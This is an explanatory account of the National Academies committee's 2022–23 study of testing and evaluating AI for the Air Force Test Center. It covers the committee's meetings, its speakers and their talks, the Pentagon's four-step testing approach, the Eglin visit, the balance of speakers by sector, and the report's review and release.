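Few members had inside knowledge of the Air Force Test Center, so the committee depended on outside speakers. The National Academies' *Public Meeting Agendas* (2023), an appendix to the report, lists 32 named speakers between April and December 2022, with about 26 hours scheduled for their talks. Twelve of those hours were in the June workshop, the only meeting for which the Academies seem to have published proceedings. For the other meetings, readers have to rely on the report's citations of speakers.

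| Date | Event | Speakers or business |
|---|---|---|
| 22 and 25 April 2022 | Kickoff | Two leaders of the Test Center; closed discussion of members' conflicts of interest |
| 27–29 June 2022 | Workshop in Washington and online | 16 speakers |
| 23 August 2022 | Data-gathering meeting | 3 speakers; draft outline and possible site visits |
| 28–29 September 2022 | Data-gathering meeting | 5 speakers; closed writing sessions |
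| 30 November 2022 | Data-gathering meeting | 2 speakers; writing |
| 6–7 December 2022 | Data-gathering meeting | 4 speakers; discussion of draft sections |
| January 2023 | Writing meeting | Planned in December; no agenda published |
| 13 March 2023 | Visit to Eglin Air Force Base | Briefings and a look at an experimental drone |
| 7 September 2023 | Publication | About sixteen and a half months after the kickoff |

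### Confusion over the workshop's dates

The official documents give different dates for the workshop. The National Academies' original agenda starts it on Monday 27 June and labels the third day "Wednesday, June 28", although that Wednesday was the 29th. The version of the agenda in the report has the same mistake. The proceedings give 28–30 June.

The Monday start is probably right. Nancy Cooke of Arizona State University spoke on the second day, and *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023), the second chapter of the National Academies' report, dates her talk to 28 June, a Tuesday.

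The National Academies published the proceedings in 2023 but do not give the month. Since the September report reprints them, they most likely appeared between January and September, at least six months after the workshop. Evan Elwell of the Academies' staff wrote them as a summary rather than a transcript. Jack Shanahan, one of the three reviewers, had taken part in the workshop as a committee member.

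### What the test squadrons had done with AI

The workshop opened with testers from three Air Force squadrons, who had little experience with AI to report. Jacob Martinez of the 47th Cyberspace Test Squadron described a project to add AI to Unified Platform, a military system for cyber operations. According to the National Academies, his squadron had looked at several vendors and estimated that licences alone would cost $75,000 to $255,000 a year. Martinez could not match industry pay for AI experts, so he suggested hiring recent graduates as paid interns for two or three years. In his experience, the Defense Department took two or three years to accept, fund and explore a new idea.

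Dave Coppler's 46th Test Squadron tests the systems that find, track and attack targets. Longstaff asked whether the squadron was considering adding AI behaviour to its simulated aircraft. Coppler replied that it did not want to until the F-15E, F-22 and F-35 had AI on board. He thought using AI to automate the test equipment was far off.

Many projects at Kendrick's 45th Test Squadron were still at the stage of large datasets and algorithms, though he said most could become full AI. The squadron had already built test data for one cloud-based command system and was meeting its developers to learn how they tested their work.

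Coppler's answer is some of the best evidence that the problem went beyond funding. Testers who want money have a reason to stress what they lack, but Coppler was content to wait. If testers wait until AI reaches the aircraft to prepare, they will be too late to influence its design.

### The Pentagon's four steps

Jane Pinelis of the CDAO, the Pentagon's data and AI office, described a much more developed approach. The National Academies record four steps:

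1. **Algorithm.** Testers run a vendor's model in a laboratory on data they have kept back. They measure its errors and how far each new input lies from the data used in training. They also check how it copes with natural changes to its inputs, and whether it can detect an attack and recover.
2. **System integration.** They connect the model to an older system that was not designed for AI, and check that the two work together reliably and securely.
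3. **Human-system integration.** They add the people who will use the system and study whether it gives them the information they need.
4. **Operational test.** They try the whole system in realistic conditions.

Pinelis called the last step, operational testing, both the easiest and the hardest. Its theory is well established and her office always had a partner for it, but autonomous systems are very difficult to test this way. She wanted many small tests in different settings instead of one big test at the end. Since nobody can test everything, she also thought testers would have to accept more risk.

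A model can pass the first step and still fail later. Chad Bieber, also of the CDAO, said that a bigger problem than the number of possible situations is that testers do not understand a model well enough to predict its behavior between two tested situations, let alone outside the tested range. Good results at both ends of a range are therefore weaker evidence of performance in between than they would be for a conventional machine.

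The committee saw a clear gap between Pinelis's office and the squadrons. Kendrick said his assessment of rigor would probably differ from hers. Shanahan pointed out that many Air Force testers were new to basic machine-learning measures, such as the F1 score, which combines a model's precision and recall.

### Broken benchmarks and human-AI teams

Matt Turek of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, thought AI evaluation was broken. Researchers compare models on narrow benchmarks, or standard tests, and then tune the models to score well. According to the National Academies, Turek said this encourages narrow, fragile systems and the tests do not expose their fragility.

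Turek also argued that military needs differ from industry's. In his account, companies have vast amounts of data, can tolerate errors and face commercial rivals, while the Defense Department has limited data, faces hostile states and suffers serious consequences from errors. This is a useful warning against copying commercial methods, but it overstates the difference in tolerance for errors. In a footnote to *Emerging AI Technologies and Future T&E Implications*, the last chapter of the National Academies' 2023 report, the committee acknowledged that makers of self-driving cars and industrial robots face testing requirements similar to the Air Force's.

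Cooke spoke about teams of people and AI. She was working on an AI teammate that would join two humans in a simulated drone crew. She argued that AI should do what it does best instead of imitating people, and that the team should train together. Developers too often optimize an AI for its own task when the teamwork matters more.

Cooke warned that research on human-AI teams could not wait until the AI existed, because by then it would be too late to influence the design. One solution is a "Wizard of Oz" experiment, in which a hidden person plays the part of the AI. Committee member Robin Murphy asked whether anyone could predict how well a human-AI team would perform, and Cooke could not think of a way to do so without watching the team work. The committee took up Cooke's suggestion that people think of AI as "a teammate of a different species", much as they think of their pets.

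### Does anyone need to trust AI before using it?

The workshop speakers disagreed about trust. Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan argued, partly as a warning, that people often adopt technology without trusting or fully understanding it. He gave the example of automated stock trading, which happens too fast for people to intervene. A software configuration error cost Knight Capital around $400 million and brought the company down, but people kept using such systems.

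Thomas Strat, who ran the drone maker DZYNE Technologies, gave the committee an example of operators trusting AI too little. According to the National Academies, he said that one of the company's autonomous aircraft had flown more than 50,000 hours in the Middle East without a mishap caused by AI error, but that problems had occurred when operators distrusted the AI and intervened, for instance during a landing approach. Strat was describing his own company's product, so an independent count would be stronger evidence.

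The committee accepted part of Wellman's argument. The report's third chapter, *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (National Academies, 2023; DAF is the Department of the Air Force), cites an unnamed speaker, very probably Wellman, who argued that a system may perform so well that leaders have to decide whether to use it without fully trusting it. But the committee also recommended caution until the Air Force had more experience.

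Other speakers had more practical advice. Bruce Draper of DARPA recommended protecting the network first, because attacking a network is easier than attacking the AI on it. He also advised controlling where models and data come from, and having people check samples of a system's output once the system is in service. Ed Zelnio of the Air Force Research Laboratory suggested a written agreement with users about the conditions in which a system should work.

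By the end of the workshop, Longstaff saw very little overlap between commercial testing and what the Air Force speakers had described. Rama Chellappa, another member, doubted that anyone yet knew what it meant to test AI.

### The later meetings

The National Academies' August agenda lists Joseph Geeseman, who managed a CDAO project to let drones carry out surveillance by themselves, Lori Westerkamp of the Air Force Research Laboratory, and John Richards of Sandia National Laboratories. In September the committee heard five more speakers:

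- Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California
- Jeff Schneider of Carnegie Mellon University, a founding member of Uber's self-driving group
- Mitch Crosswait of the Pentagon's operational-test office
- Eric Nelson of Morse Corp.
- Neil Serebryany of CalypsoAI

Crosswait's talk is the easiest of these to trace because the National Academies summarise it at length. A footnote dates it to 28 September 2023, three weeks after the report came out, but the correct year is 2022. Crosswait said there were almost no earlier military studies of AI testing to draw on. His office wanted to prevent "intolerable outcomes", though somebody would have to define these for each system. He also raised the idea of a protected reserve of training data that the military could use to rebuild a model after an attack.

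The committee adopted one of his office's recommendations almost directly. It agreed that any substantial update to a safety-critical or mission-critical AI system should pass a new operational test before troops use it. That test could take place in a realistic simulation, which would be faster.

Morse and CalypsoAI build testing tools for the Defense Department. The committee learned that one developer's work on Project Maven had cut the time needed to evaluate a model from months to hours. It also found that such tools mostly checked the accuracy of image-recognition models in isolation, so they would cover little more than the first of Pinelis's four steps.

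On 30 November, the committee heard Riccardo Mariani of Nvidia and then Colonel Tucker Hamilton of Eglin. The committee describes a presentation by a representative of Nvidia's vehicle-safety group, probably Mariani, who assumed that every AI system can fail and that no known formal method can prove one correct.

Nvidia pairs a neural network with conventional rule-based software, and a third program chooses the safer decision. If two programs each fail once in a thousand uses and their failures are independent, both will fail together only once in a million uses. But two neural networks may share a weakness and fail for the same reason, so engineers cannot simply multiply their failure rates. Even with two different kinds of software, the lower rate holds only if engineers can show that the two are sufficiently independent.

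A briefing from a working group on AI safety standards also led directly to a recommendation. The group described its draft report, and the committee advised the Air Force to use the draft as a starting point. The agendas do not list anyone as representing the group, so one of the other speakers probably presented its work.

The December speakers were Nicholas Carlini of Google Brain, Michael Cox of Nvidia, and Alex Kotran and Michael Kanaan, who spoke for an AI education charity. The committee credits the "Chief Architect" of an unnamed company with explaining how to adapt traditional safety engineering to AI. This was probably Cox, who was Nvidia's chief architect.

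Other contributions are harder to trace. A footnote in the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), the chapter on attacks, credits a Defense Department cybersecurity strategy to five of the committee's speakers: Nathan VanHoudnos, Draper, Richards, Schneider and Carlini. Someone seems to have merged two references. The footnote suggests that the chapter drew on all five talks, but it doesn't show which points came from whom.

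The committee also repeated an unnamed speaker's claim that the complexity of AI models was doubling every two months. It called this rate "staggering" and expected that the Air Force's testers would be unable to keep up. Readers cannot check the claim because the report does not name the speaker or define complexity.

### ChatGPT arrived during the study

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the day Mariani and Hamilton spoke. The committee had heard 26 of its 32 speakers before that day, and only four, all in December, spoke after it. Nobody from OpenAI appears on the agendas.

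The workshop had therefore covered an earlier generation of language models. Turek said in June that the best of them lacked basic comprehension and failed simple but uncommon questions, a description that soon went out of date.

For newer models, the committee relied largely on published work and misread some of it. Its report reproduces two charts from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, which plot how often the model is right against how confident it is. The committee took confidence to mean the "availability" of an answer, and concluded that safety guardrails had made the model less correct. The charts show that after further training, the model's confidence became a less reliable guide to whether it was right, which is different from giving more wrong answers. A speaker who had built such a model could have pointed this out.

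### The visit to Eglin

The report's preface mentions a visit to Eglin, but its list of agendas stops at 7 December 2022. The National Academies separately published the programme for the visit, which took place on 13 March 2023 from 8:30 a.m. to 4 p.m.

Hamilton, the operations-group commander and the department's chief of AI test and operations, opened the day with a briefing on AI and autonomy. He had already spoken to the committee in November, when he described AI courses that his group was developing for testers.

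The programme then covered four projects:

- **ADAX** (Autonomy, Data and AI Experimentation) is Eglin's new proving ground, which the department's chief data and AI office runs jointly with AFWERX, the Air Force's innovation arm.
- **Collaborative Combat Aircraft** is a program to develop drones that fly alongside crewed fighters.
- **VENOM** adds autonomous functions to F-16s, at first with a pilot on board.
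- **The XQ-58 Valkyrie** is an experimental uncrewed aircraft. Members had three and a half hours to visit its site on nearby Okaloosa Island, about half the day.

Major Riley Livermore gave the ADAX briefing. He is probably the R. A. Livermore who co-wrote a 2020 Air Force handbook on testing autonomous aircraft. The handbook excludes AI-based autonomy by design, but the committee thought the Air Force could extend it.

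According to the National Academies, few of these projects had AI capabilities of their own at that stage, and much of the early difficulty was in building or modifying the aircraft. The committee therefore learned more from the visit about what Eglin would soon have to test than about how well Eglin could test AI.

### Who spoke, and who did not

Half of the 32 speakers came from the Defense Department, counting Kanaan, who was an Air Force fellow at Harvard.

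| Sector | Number | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 10 | Dertien, Roessig, Martinez, Coppler, Kendrick, Zelnio, Bjorkman, Westerkamp, Hamilton, Kanaan |
| Rest of the Defense Department | 6 | Pinelis, Bieber, Turek, Draper, Geeseman, Crosswait |
| Universities | 6 | Wellman, Bellingham, Cooke, Yu, Gil, Schneider |
| Companies | 6 | Strat, Nelson, Serebryany, Mariani, Carlini, Cox |
| Federally funded laboratories and research centers | 3 | Brown, VanHoudnos, Richards |
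| Nonprofit organization | 1 | Kotran |

At least six speakers belonged to the Test Center, including its commander, Major General Evan Dertien, and its vice commander, Colonel Keith Roessig. But the agendas list nobody from the Air Force's own operational-test center, the Space Force, or an ordinary unit that used AI. The gap is notable because the charge concerned operational conditions and the committee repeatedly stressed the importance of users.

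Six speakers worked for the same employers as five committee members: Mariani and Cox for Nvidia, VanHoudnos for the Software Engineering Institute, Olivia Brown for MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Richards for Sandia, and Bin Yu for the University of California, Berkeley. A broader count would add Schneider of Carnegie Mellon, which runs the Software Engineering Institute, and Jim Bellingham and Bieber, whom the agendas link to Johns Hopkins.

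Some overlap is hard to avoid in a specialised field, and one talk from a member's laboratory is unlikely to sway a committee. Nvidia, which supplies carmakers with chips and software, played a larger part. The National Academies credit the company for all eight figures in the chapter that compares the Air Force with industry. Much of the evidence about commercial practice therefore came from one supplier, which also employed Casterline, one of the co-chairs.

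### Review and release

The committee was still working on the text in the spring of 2023. A footnote in the report's second chapter cites a web page accessed on 27 April, six weeks after the Eglin visit. The National Academies do not give dates for the outside review, but much of it probably took place between late April and the summer.

Steve Bellovin of Columbia University and Bob Sproull of the University of Massachusetts Amherst oversaw the review. Their job was to make sure the committee considered every comment carefully. According to the National Academies, the reviewers did not see the final draft, and nobody asked them to endorse the conclusions.

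The report came out on 7 September 2023, nine months after the last talk listed on the agendas. In Blatt's press release, Longstaff said the committee expected AI to be embedded throughout the department over the next decade. Crosswait had urged the committee to share its findings with the whole Defense Department, and the Academies published the report openly.
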